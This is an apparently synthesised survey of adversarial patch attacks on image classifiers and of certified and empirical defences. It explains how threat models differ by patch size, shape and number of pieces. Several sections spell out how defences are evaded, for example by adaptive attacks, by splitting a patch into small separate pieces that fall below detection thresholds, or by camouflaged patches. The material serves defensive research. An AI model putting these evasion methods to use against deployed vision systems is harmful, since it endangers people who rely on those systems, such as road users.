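# Defending image classifiers against large and non-contiguous adversarial patches

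## Adversarial patches and what it means to defend against them

An adversarial patch is a region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set to any values to make a classifier mislabel the image. The attacker can paste the patch into a digital file, or print it and stick it on an object that a camera will photograph. Researchers have proposed defences since about 2018, some with a mathematical proof. Most of these defences assume a single compact patch that covers about 1 to 3% of the image. An attacker can also use a larger patch, or several pieces spread over the image, and the effect of doing so depends on the kind of defence.

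### What a classifier outputs and what a patch changes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. It is nearly always a neural network, which computes a probability for each class and returns the most probable one. Researchers often test classifiers on two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has photographs from 1,000 classes, so random guessing is right only about 0.1% of the time (Xiang and Mittal, *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*). Papers on patch defences mostly scale these photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and smaller images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total.

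The patch share is the percentage of an image's pixels that the attacker controls, summed over all pieces of the patch. A 5×5-pixel patch has a patch share of 2.4% on CIFAR-10 but 0.05% on ImageNet, so a patch's size in pixels means little without the image size.

Most early work on fooling classifiers dealt with faint perturbations. There the attacker may alter every pixel, but each one only by a small amount, so that a person notices no difference. A patch attacker works under the opposite restriction: most pixels stay exactly as they were, while the few inside the patch may go from black to white, in full view of anyone who looks. In symbols, let x be the original image, let p be a grid with 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let z be any content the attacker likes. The attacked image is then

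x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The threat model is the stated set of changes that the attacker may make, which here means the list of permitted regions p: their size, shape, number and position.

Patches are worth studying largely because they resemble attacks on physical objects. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) argue that attackers alter real objects with stickers or paint, and that the object fills only part of the camera's view, so the attacker controls a limited number of pixels. A camera may also fail to register faint changes.

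A contiguous patch is a single connected piece, in most papers a square. A distributed patch consists of several separate pieces. In a sparse (L0) attack, the only limit is on the number of changed pixels, which may lie anywhere.

A small square patch is enough to make an undefended classifier mislabel an image. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used network, with a patch covering 3% of the pixels, and the network mislabelled 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

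### The first patch attacks

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) made adversarial patches widely known by using a printed sticker to fool the classifier VGG16. The classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker lay beside the banana. The patch was universal, meaning that the same sticker worked in scenes it had not been designed for. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective. Brown and colleagues concluded that defending only against small perturbations was insufficient, since an attacker may not care whether anyone notices the change.

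That first patch was large by later standards. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that it had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions, and about 35% when its designers disguised it as something harmless. *LaVAN*'s own patches covered 2% of the image and sat near a corner, away from the main object. On photographs not used to make them, patches restricted to valid pixel values removed the correct label in 78.9% of attempts and produced the attacker's chosen label in 74.1%.

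The two groups disagreed about why this works. Brown and colleagues argued that a patch is far more salient to the network than any natural object, so it outweighs the rest of the scene. Karmon and colleagues computed which pixels would have to change to restore the right label, and found that much of the required change, in some cases nearly all of it, was outside the patch. If Karmon and colleagues are right, a defender cannot rely on the network's response to locate the patch.

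*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) applied a method called RP2 to road signs. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and their classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every image from a fixed camera and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They had built the classifier themselves, for 17 kinds of sign, and they cropped each image by hand before classifying it. With rougher cropping, the rate of intended misclassification fell to about 70% on average. The attack used a set of stickers rather than one square, so non-contiguous patches date from the beginning of research on adversarial patches.

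These attacks remain in use. *PatchBlock*, a defence for small devices (2026), still includes the 2017 patch among its test attacks. Researchers now also study patch attacks on robots. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) concerns patches against models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. A single patch can disturb a whole series of actions in these models.

### What the attacker knows and wants

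A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and all its internal weights, and can use them to calculate how each pixel affects the output, while a black-box attacker lacks this access. Brown and colleagues simulated a black-box attack by fitting a patch to four networks and trying it on a fifth. The distinction is standard in computer security, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates white-box from black-box evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

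Attacks can also be targeted, meaning they succeed only if the classifier outputs one particular wrong label, or untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts. Untargeted attacks are easier to carry out and therefore harder to stop, so designers of defences normally test against them.

The most important question in judging a defence is whether the attack is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. Chiang and colleagues tested Local Gradient Smoothing, a defence that dampens the parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, against patches covering 2% of each ImageNet photograph. The classifier labelled 78% of the images correctly when the attack was designed without considering the defence, but only 14% when the attack took the smoothing step into account. The attacker could place the patch only in the corners of the image, a tighter restriction than most threat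 models impose.

A defence can withstand an attack labelled "adaptive" and still be breakable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested adaptively. These defences addressed perturbations of limited overall size rather than patches, but the fault lay in the testing, because designers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tuned to the specific defence.

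### Tests, proofs, labels and alarms

An empirical defence relies on tests of this sort. A certified defence adds a proof that, on certain images, no attack within the threat model can change the outcome. Tests and proofs both bound the share of images that keep the right label under the most damaging patch and position the threat model permits. Exhaustive search for that worst case is infeasible, because a five-by-five patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 784 possible positions, and its 25 pixels, with three colour values each, allow about 10^180 fillings. An attack finds some harmful patches and probably misses others, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true share. A proof gives a lower bound, because it may fail on images that no permitted patch would break.

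Defences also differ in whether they provide recovery, which means returning the correct label despite the patch, or detection, which means only raising an alarm. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines certified recovery to mean that if the defence certifies a clean image x, it must return the same label for x and for every patched version of x that the threat model allows. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines a certified detector as one that must issue a warning for every permitted patched version that would receive a wrong label.

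Detection is the easier task, and it is enough for some purposes. At a security checkpoint, staff can inspect whatever triggers a warning and let the rest through. But an attacker can trigger warnings on purpose, and *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) notes that a system that declines to answer is of little use in a driverless car with nobody to take over. A detector that warned about every image would meet the formal definition of detection, so a detection result is meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate.

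### Three measures on 100 images

Papers report three kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof guarantees a correct label under every attack in the threat model. The three can differ widely, as an invented example with 100 test images shows. In it, the classifier faces a non-adaptive attack and then an adaptive one, both within the threat model.

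| Images | No attack | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack | Proof of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | right | right | right | yes |
| 7 | right | right | right | no |
| 18 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 10 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |

Clean accuracy is 90%. Robust accuracy is 80% against the non-adaptive attack and 62% against the adaptive one, so testing only the non-adaptive attack would overstate robustness. Certified accuracy is 55%. The true worst-case accuracy lies between 55% and 62%, because nobody has found a patch that breaks the seven images in the second row or proved that none exists. A stronger attack could lower the 62% and a tighter proof could raise the 55%, but no attack within the threat model can push accuracy below 55%.

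The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is narrow in some published results and wide in others. For a five-by-five patch on CIFAR-10, the certified defence of Chiang and colleagues scored 33.9% on clean images, 29.1% under attack and 24.9% certified. The last two figures are close, but the defence greatly reduced clean accuracy, as an undefended network scored 66.5% on clean images (and 0.4% under attack). *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.7% clean, 85.7% under attack and 60.0% certified for a defended ResNet-50 on German traffic signs. The attack targeted the undefended network, so the 85.7% corresponds to the non-adaptive column of the table, and worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 60.0% and 85.7%.

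Robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy. Digital Watermarking is a defence that erases the image region to which the network's output is most sensitive. On CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 45.3% on clean images and 59.3% under a non-adaptive attack, because it tended to erase the patch when there was one and part of the object when there wasn't. The adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 15.6%.

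### Where a certificate stops

A certificate guarantees that the outcome holds for every image the threat model lets the attacker produce. PatchCleanser, a recovery defence that covers parts of the image with masks, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against one square patch of 2% of the pixels. The certified accuracy holds whatever the patch contains, wherever it is placed and however much the attacker knows about the defence.

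Certified accuracy is also measured on labelled test images. Checking such a certificate requires the true label, which is unknown for a new photograph from a camera in use, and that photograph may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou et al.) proves that if a patch has already changed the classifier's prediction for an image, that image can never pass the certification test under existing masking defences, even if the clean original did. The original's certificate does not cover a further patch either, because it allows for only one. The paper's method, which examines copies of the image under up to four masks at once, reached 35.1% certified accuracy on patched ImageNet images, for patches 16 pixels wide.

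Whether a certificate covers an attack depends more on the shape and position of the altered area than on its size. A certificate against a square also covers any shape that fits inside the square, as Chiang and colleagues observe, because an attacker who may change every pixel in the square may also leave some unchanged. For example, a certificate might cover one square of 32 by 32 pixels on an ImageNet photograph, which is 2% of the image. Two stickers of five by five pixels placed close together fit inside such a square, so the certificate covers them. If the attacker moves one sticker to the opposite corner of the photograph, no permitted square contains both, and the certificate no longer applies, even though the stickers cover only 0.1% of the image. The classifier may still give the right label, but only a test or a different proof could establish that.

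## Patch size and contiguity, and what published defences assume about them

Let R be the list of regions that a threat model permits, each region p being a set of pixels. From an original image x, the attacker can then produce exactly these images:

A(x) = { x′ : for some region p in R, x′ equals x at every pixel outside p }.

The attacker can put any content in the patch, and defences usually let the attacker choose its position too, by listing the same shape everywhere it fits in the image. Threat models therefore differ mainly in the size, shape and number of the pieces that make up a region.

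A certificate against a square also covers any shape inside the square, and the same rule applies to lists of regions. If every region in R fits inside some region of a second list S, a certificate against S also holds against R, but one against R gives no guarantee for the rest of S.

### Share, pieces, shape and the defender's knowledge

Papers often describe a patch only by the share of the image it covers, as in "a 2% patch". This omits the number and shape of its pieces and whether the defender knows the patch's size in advance, each of which can change the result even when the share stays the same.

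Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on 500 ImageNet photographs to measure the effect of splitting a patch. Certified accuracy was 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two squares of 1% each. The attacker controls about the same number of pixels in both cases, but two squares can lie far apart.

Shape had a similar effect in the same tests. PatchCleanser certified 68.2% of the images against a 1% square and 49.8% against any rectangle of up to 1%. The second figure is lower because the defence had to protect each image against thousands of shapes at once, from a strip one pixel high to a square of 22 by 22, so it does not show that long rectangles do more damage than squares.

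Some defences are far more sensitive to shape. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) let a classifier vote on many narrow vertical strips of the image, and certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5×5 square. In *Efficient Certified Defenses against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) tested the same defence against 24-pixel patches, one pixel smaller than the square. Certified accuracy fell close to zero when the patch was 24 pixels wide and one high, or 12 wide and two high, because a wide patch touches most of the strips. Their own defence, BagCert, kept certified accuracy at 40% or more for every 24-pixel shape they tried.

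PatchCleanser needs an upper limit on patch size in advance because it chooses its masks to fit that limit. The guarantee does not hold if the limit is too low, while too high a limit keeps the guarantee valid but for fewer images. The proof depends only on the masks, so a defender who prepares for a 64-pixel square gets 46.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet even if every attacker uses a 32-pixel square, compared with 62.1% if the defender had known the true size. Overestimating the patch size barely reduces clean accuracy.

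*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes that the patch is a solid rectangle of known size and unknown position, although its masks also hide anything smaller. De-randomized smoothing and BagCert predict a label without using the patch size and need it only to check whether the certificate holds, so one trained model can be certified at several sizes. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi found that the best strip width did not seem to depend on the patch size, and Metzen and Yatsura trained BagCert for a range of sizes at once.

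### From one square to any set of pixels

The table orders the common threat models from narrow to broad by fixing the number of pixels at 1,024, which is 2% of a 224 by 224 image, and relaxing the conditions on where they lie. The numbers of possible placements are calculated from the geometry, and those for separate pieces include placements in which the pieces overlap.

| Regions the attacker may choose | Number of regions |
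|---|---|
| One square of 32×32 | 37,249 |
| Any rectangle of exactly 1,024 pixels | 146,645 |
| Four squares of 16×16 | about 1.5 × 10^17 |
| 256 groups of 2×2 pixels, anywhere | more than 10^541 |
| Any 1,024 pixels | about 10^2,169 |

By the rule above, a certificate for the last row would cover all the others, and a certificate for any row would cover the first, since four 16-pixel squares can be pushed together into one 32-pixel square. Certificates for the second and third rows would not cover each other's patches. A rectangle of 8 by 128 pixels does not fit inside four 16-pixel squares, which reach only 64 pixels when laid end to end. A defence against several squares may therefore fail against one long strip, and vice versa.

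The same caution applies to PatchCleanser's tests with one 2% square and with two 1% squares. The two smaller squares cannot cover the larger one, because each is about 22 pixels high and the larger square is 32. Neither threat model contains the other, so the lower certified accuracy for two squares was measured and does not follow from the definitions.

Allowing a second patch of the same size greatly broadens the threat model. One 32-pixel square has 193 possible positions along each side of the image, or 193² = 37,249 in all. Two such squares that do not overlap have about 631 million possible arrangements, roughly 17,000 times as many, while the share of the image the attacker controls only doubles, from 2% to 4%.

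A defender can sometimes replace a long list of regions with a short list of larger ones. Xiang and colleagues did this for rectangles of up to 1% of the image, or about 502 pixels. A rectangle at most 5 pixels high fits inside a 5×224 strip. One that is 6 to 12 pixels high can be at most 502/6 pixels wide, which rounds down to 83, so it fits inside 12×83. Four more steps of this kind give 23×38, 39×20, 84×12 and 224×5. Each of the thousands of possible rectangles fits inside at least one of these six shapes, but each shape is between 1.5 and 2.2 times as large as the biggest patch it guards against. The defence therefore loses more of the picture, which helps to explain the drop from 68.2% to 49.8%.

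No such shortcut exists for the last row of the table, where the attacker may choose any 1,024 pixels, because a region containing every possible choice would be the whole image. As Levine and Feizi point out, an attack with an m×m patch is a special case of a sparse attack on m² pixels, so a defence against sparse attacks also works against patches. When they tried one on 5×5 patches, its certified accuracy was much lower than that of their own method, which benefits from assuming that the attacked pixels are contiguous.

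### Converting sides to shares

Some papers give the size of a square patch as its side in pixels, and others as its share of the image. A square of side m on an image of side n has a share of (m/n)², so doubling the side quadruples the share. For 224 by 224 images, the conversion is as follows.

| Side in pixels | 16 | 32 | 39 | 64 | 96 | 112 | 158 | 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch share | 0.5% | 2% | 3% | 8% | 18% | 25% | 50% | 73% |

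Xiang and colleagues describe a patch of 112 by 112 pixels as "half of the image size", which can mislead because the patch has half the image's width and height but covers a quarter of its area. A square covering half of the image would be about 158 pixels wide.

Papers also differ in image resolution. Levine and Feizi used ImageNet images of 299 by 299 pixels and a 42 by 42 patch, which covers 1.97% of the image. Metzen and Yatsura used images of 224 by 224, so they chose a 32 by 32 patch, which covers 2.04%, to make the results comparable. On the small images of CIFAR-10, a 10 by 10 patch covers 9.8%.

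How much an attacker gains from covering more of the image depends on the classifier. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) attacked an undefended classifier for MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel handwritten digits. On 100 images, they tried every position for a patch that would produce one particular, very unlikely wrong digit. They succeeded on 19% of the images with a 4×4 patch (2% of the image), 45% with 6×6 (4.6%) and 80% with 8×8 (8.2%). These rates would have been higher if any wrong digit had counted as a success. An undefended ImageNet classifier is even more vulnerable. The attack reported with PatchGuard succeeded almost every time with 3% of the pixels, so on ImageNet images a larger patch helps mainly against a defended classifier.

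"Large" means a patch share above 5%, which on a 224×224-pixel image is a square at least 51 pixels wide. This threshold is a convention that falls between the largest size in the main tests described below (3.2%) and the sizes from about 8% upwards that a few papers also examine.

### What ten defences assume

The table lists ten defences, the threat model each is built for, and the patch sizes in its main tests. PATCHCURE (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is related to PatchCleanser but runs faster. Fashion MNIST is a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST.

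| Defence | Regions assumed | Patch share in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing (no certificate) | One square | 2% on ImageNet, according to Levine and Feizi |
| Interval bounds, Chiang and colleagues | One square | 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and 3.2% on MNIST, according to Levine and Feizi |
| De-randomized smoothing, Levine and Feizi | One square | 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 3.2% on MNIST, 2% on ImageNet |
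| Minority Reports, McCoyd and colleagues | One square up to a known size; another shape if known in advance | 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 3.2% on MNIST and Fashion MNIST |
| PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues | One contiguous region with a known upper limit on its size; mainly a square | 1, 2 and 3% on ImageNet, 0.4 and 2.4% on CIFAR-10, as listed in the PatchCleanser paper |
| BagCert, Metzen and Yatsura | Any stated list of regions, for example all rectangles of n pixels | 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 2% on ImageNet |
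| PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues | One square with a known upper limit on its size | 1, 2 and 3% on ImageNet, 0.4 and 2.4% on CIFAR-10 |
| PATCHCURE, Xiang and colleagues | One square of estimated size | 2% on ImageNet |
| CertMask, Lyu and colleagues | One solid rectangle of known size | 1, 2 and 3% on ImageNet, 0.4 and 2.4% on CIFAR-10 |
| MRCert, Zhou and colleagues | One contiguous square | 0.5% on ImageNet (16 pixels wide) in the headline result |

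Apart from restricting the patch region, the threat models of the certified defences place few limits on the attacker, who may even put the patch on top of the object to be recognised. The restrictions on the region have barely changed in the years the table covers. CertMask (2025) uses the same test sizes as PatchCleanser, and MRCert (2026) again assumes a single square patch.

The main tests of all ten defences use a single patch covering at most 3.2% of the image. The ten are not a complete list, but two of the papers describe the wider field similarly. Xiang and colleagues call one 2% square a popular setting "used in most existing works", and Lyu and colleagues say they chose patch sizes common in earlier work.

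The supplementary experiments are more varied. At least four of the ten defences have results for a large patch:

- Levine and Feizi certified CIFAR-10 images against squares of up to 9×9 pixels, or 7.9% of the image, and describe the certified accuracy at that size as still high.
- Metzen and Yatsura went up to 10×10 pixels on the same images, or 9.8%, with a single trained model.
- Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet far beyond its usual range. Certified accuracy was 46.1% at 64 pixels (8%) and 20.5% at 112 pixels (25%).
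- PATCHCURE's tests extend to squares of 192 pixels, which cover 73% of the image. Its fastest version lost certified accuracy soonest as the patch grew.

PatchCleanser's figure of 20.5% is low for practical use but far above chance, and the older defences in the same comparison did worse. De-randomized smoothing certified no images once the patch was 96 pixels wide, or 18% of the image. These results show that a defence's rank against patches covering 2% of the image is a poor guide to how it will do at 20%, since certified accuracy falls faster for some defences than for others as the patch grows.

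Tests with more than one patch are rarer. PatchCleanser was tested against two 1% squares, and PATCHCURE against two 32-pixel squares on ImageNet. The version of PATCHCURE that certified 46.8% of the images against one such square certified 34.9% against two. However, the second square doubles the share of the image the attacker controls as well as adding a separate piece. PatchCleanser's comparison keeps that share the same, so it is better evidence that separation by itself makes certification harder.

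Two further papers consider multiple patches without adopting a broader threat model. Xiang and colleagues discuss extending PatchGuard to several patches in one appendix and test other patch shapes in another. Zhou and colleagues have to allow for a second patch when MRCert certifies an image that already contains one. When MRCert infers that an image may already contain two or more patches, it returns a label but no certificate.

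The two patches cover about 2% of the image in PatchCleanser's test and 4% in PATCHCURE's, so neither experiment tests several patches that together cover a large share of the image. An attacker could use such patches, for example by adding more stickers to a stop sign like the one in Eykholt and colleagues' experiments, or by making the stickers bigger.

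## Recognising a patch by its appearance

A person can usually spot an adversarial patch at a glance, whether it is a toaster sticker beside a banana or black and white strips on a stop sign. The earliest patch defences tried to automate this. They find the odd-looking area of an image and darken, blank or paint over it before passing the image to the classifier. None has been proven to be robust, but they work with an existing classifier, and most need little computing time.

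A defence that recognises a patch by its appearance works only if the patch looks different from the rest of the image and occupies a small, compact part of it. *ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023) relies on this premise when it cuts the image into overlapping fragments and searches for the few that are unlike the others. Other defences measure the difference by the contrast between neighbouring pixels, by an area's influence on the classifier's output, or with a second network trained on examples of patches.

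### Damping sharp contrasts

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, observed that the patches known at the time consisted of noise in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Their defence has four steps:

1. At each pixel, measure the change in brightness to the neighbouring pixel horizontally (a) and vertically (b), and combine the two into the image gradient G = √(a² + b²).
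2. Rescale the gradients to run from 0 to 1 across the image: g = (G − G_min) / (G_max − G_min).
3. Divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. Keep g in the blocks where its average exceeds 0.1, and set it to zero everywhere else.
4. Darken each pixel in proportion to what remains of g:

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λg),

where λ sets the strength of the damping and the product λg cannot exceed 1. The main setting is λ = 2.3.

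In the following invented example, G runs from 0 to 1.25 across the image, and all three pixels start with a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pixel | a, b | G | g | Block average | λg | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the patch | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | above 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.064 |
| In the patch | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | above 0.1 | 1 (capped) | 0 |
| In the sky | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | below 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

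The third step leaves smooth areas and thin, isolated edges unchanged. If a sharp edge one pixel wide crosses a block, with g = 0.9 on 15 of its 225 pixels, the average is 0.06, which is below the threshold. An edge two pixels wide raises the average to 0.12, so the defence darkens it. Dense natural texture, such as fur or leaves, can also exceed the threshold.

Naseer and colleagues tested the defence on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network and LaVAN patches near the border. The attack did not take the defence into account. The last row gives their results for digital watermarking.

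| Accuracy | No patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | 4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.6% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Smoothing, λ = 1.5 | 72.7% | 67.7% | 64.1% | 55.7% |
| Smoothing, λ = 2.3 | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| Digital watermarking | 52.8% | 67.7% | 66.2% | 64.6% |

Smoothing also restored the correct label on 90.5% of 1,000 images with a toaster patch covering 10% of the image. But when Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried it on a different network against the same type of patch, it raised accuracy only from 39.3% to 53.9%. The settings may explain part of the difference, since Chiang and colleagues found that smoothing and watermarking depend heavily on parameters that users have to tune by hand.

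### Masking the most influential area

Digital watermarking is named by analogy with removing a watermark from a photograph. The defence, described in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018), starts from a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's output. The influential pixels in a natural image are fairly scattered, whereas a patch tends to produce a dense cluster. The defence selects the pixels above a saliency threshold, fills small gaps between them, discards connected areas below a minimum size, and blanks out the selected areas that remain.

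The clean accuracy in the table above is low because the defence blanks part of the object when an image has no patch. Hayes reported a smaller drop, from 74.2% to 65.4%, for the VGG-19 network.

The defence worked best against patches that strongly influenced the classifier's output. When patches covered 2% of the pixels, it recovered the correct label for 98.0% of the images on which the attack had produced a wrong label of the attacker's choice with high confidence. It recovered only 63.0% when the attack had stopped as soon as any wrong label appeared. A patch that barely succeeds has less influence on the output, so it shows up less clearly in the saliency map.

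### When the attacker knows the defence

Attackers usually improve a patch in small steps, calculating at each step how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's output. The block threshold in smoothing disrupts this calculation because it is all-or-nothing. Naseer and colleagues tested an attack that ran the defence on each trial patch but left it out when calculating the next change. The attack produced the intended wrong label on 18% of 1,000 images, compared with 88% without a defence. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes smoothing as the most resistant to this kind of attack among the defences compared.

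Chiang and colleagues included the damping in the calculation. The thresholds still gave the attack no useful information, but the multiplication by 1 − λg gave enough. For watermarking, the simpler method of leaving the defence out of the calculation was enough. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for three patch sizes, which for smoothing are about 2, 3 and 4% of the image.

| Defence | Attack | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
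|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Not adaptive | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Smoothing | Adaptive | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Watermarking | Not adaptive | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Watermarking | Adaptive | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The effect of patch size was hard to see in the non-adaptive tests. As the patch grew from 42 to 60 pixels, smoothing lost about a tenth of its accuracy against the non-adaptive attack but nearly four fifths against the adaptive one.

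On small images, a defended network could do worse than an undefended one. With 2×2 patches on MNIST, the undefended network labelled 80.1% of the attacked images correctly, while the network with smoothing labelled 60.7% correctly under the adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 25.4% without a defence, 24.2% with smoothing and 20.2% with watermarking. These results led Chiang and colleagues to develop their certified defence, which does not depend on what a patch looks like.

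The same weakness affects any defence that gives patch content z a score s(z) for how strange it looks and removes the patch if the score exceeds a threshold t. The attacker can still use any content with s(z) ≤ t, so the defence succeeds only if none of that content fools the classifier. Lowering t restricts the attacker, but if t falls below the scores of ordinary fur, leaves and lettering, the defence damages clean images. A usable threshold therefore always admits content that resembles ordinary texture, and the method does not guarantee that such content is harmless.

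### Training a network to find patches

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, trained a second network to estimate, for each pixel, the probability that an attacker has left it alone. A cut-off at 0.5 turns these estimates into a mask M, with 1 for the pixels to keep and 0 for the rest. The defence widens the masked area by a few pixels, because the network tends to miss the border of the patch, and fills it with the average pixel value X̄ of the dataset:

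X′ = X ⊙ M + X̄ ⊙ (1 − M).

The patch-finding network first trains on patches that target only the classifier. Once it finds most of these, the researchers use every training step to generate new patches that target both the classifier and the patch-finding network. The defence is therefore trained against adaptive attacks before it is tested.

This improved greatly on the older methods. On ImageNet, with rectangular patches covering 2% of the image, PatchZero's accuracy was 81.5% without an attack, 75.6% under a non-adaptive attack and 55.5% under the adaptive version of the same attack. A second adaptive attack reduced it only to 70.0%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy against a 2% square patch was 62.1%, which is a guaranteed minimum, unlike PatchZero's 55.5%. The two results came from different classifiers, so the comparison is rough.

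PatchZero also depends on the kinds of patch in its training data. Xu and colleagues trained versions of it on different attacks and tested each version on all of them, without adaptive attacks. A version trained on one type of conspicuous patch reached 81.1% accuracy against that type, but 67.0% against a subtler one. Training on the subtler patches gave 77% to 81% accuracy against every type, so a defender benefits from including patches that are hard to see. One of the remaining failures was a patch that the network missed because its texture resembled the background.

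### A patch that people do not notice

*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) describes patches designed to resemble the part of the image they replace. In a study, 28 participants, most of whom knew about adversarial examples, compared attacked images with the clean originals. They correctly identified the attacked image in 4.2% of the pairs with these patches, and in 94.5% of the pairs with patches made by a simpler method, which limits the change to each pixel to 16 of 255 brightness levels.

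The researchers then tested five kinds of patch against six defences. All the patches targeted an undefended ResNet-50 and aimed for the label "toaster". They measured 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of the image. The defences were:

- digital watermarking
- Jedi, which searches for areas with high entropy (a measure of disorder) and paints over them
- Jujutsu, which uses saliency to find the patch and a generative network to fill the gap
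- SAC, which trains a network to outline patches
- DIFFender and DiffPAD, which use image-generating diffusion models to locate and replace them.

The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier still labelled "toaster" after the defence had processed them. The GDPA attack blends a generated pattern into the image.

| Defence | Brown and colleagues | LaVAN | GDPA | Limited change per pixel | Dutta and Zhang |
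|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 1.4 | 54.0 | 1.3 | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| Jedi | 46.8 | 50.9 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 78.6 |
| Jujutsu | 0.0 | 0.3 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| SAC | 2.7 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 100 |
| DIFFender | 35.5 | 53.2 | 57.0 | 95.7 | 99.8 |
| DiffPAD | 33.2 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 92.1 | 98.6 |

The invisible patch succeeded in at least 78.6% of cases against every defence, although it was not designed with any of them in mind. An adaptive attack might succeed more often. Five of the six defences also let through more than two thirds of the patches with limited change per pixel, which participants noticed in nearly every pair. A low figure in the table does not mean that the defence restored the right label, because the classifier may have given another wrong one.

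Saliency was of little use for finding the invisible patches. In about 70% of cases, the point that most influenced the classifier lay outside the patch. This fits Karmon and colleagues' finding that a patch need not dominate the classifier's response.

The patch was about seven times as large as in a typical defence test, which probably helped. If a classifier's output shifted in proportion to the change in each pixel, and the attack needed a certain total shift, an attacker who controlled 14% of the image instead of 2% would need only about a seventh of the change per pixel. Real networks are not this simple, but Dutta and Zhang found that larger patches were more successful and harder to see, and that the method became less effective at small sizes. The study therefore leaves open how well an inconspicuous patch covering 2% of the image would work. It also did not test local gradient smoothing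 or PatchZero.

### Size, separate pieces and repair

Camouflage can get a patch past these defences. Many of them also have built-in limits on patch size or shape, so even a conspicuous patch can escape detection if it is large or in several pieces.

In local gradient smoothing, the limit comes from averaging over blocks. If the gradient is computed from simple differences between adjacent pixels, an isolated piece of 3 by 3 pixels on a plain background can affect it at no more than 21 positions, namely its own nine pixels and the twelve next to its sides. Even if g were 1 at all of them, the block average would be 21/225, or 0.093, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the defence would leave the piece untouched whatever it contained.

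The method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues can miss small patches and may cover only part of a large one. It uses fragments 20 pixels wide, placed every 10 pixels, and ignores any cluster of fewer than about 20 to 30 suspicious fragments. A 32-pixel square touches at least 25 fragments. If the attacker splits it into four separate 16-pixel squares, each touches at most 16 fragments, too few to form a cluster by itself. For each cluster, the method neutralises an area at most 50 pixels wide, which is 61% of a 64-pixel square.

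The minimum area in digital watermarking has a similar effect. Hayes measured it by spreading out the changed pixels while keeping their share of the image at 2%. The attacker knew how the defence worked but had to estimate its settings. The defence recovered 98.0% of the images when the pixels formed one compact patch, but only 73.3% when they were scattered within a tenth of the image, 29.9% within a quarter and 4.6% across the whole image.

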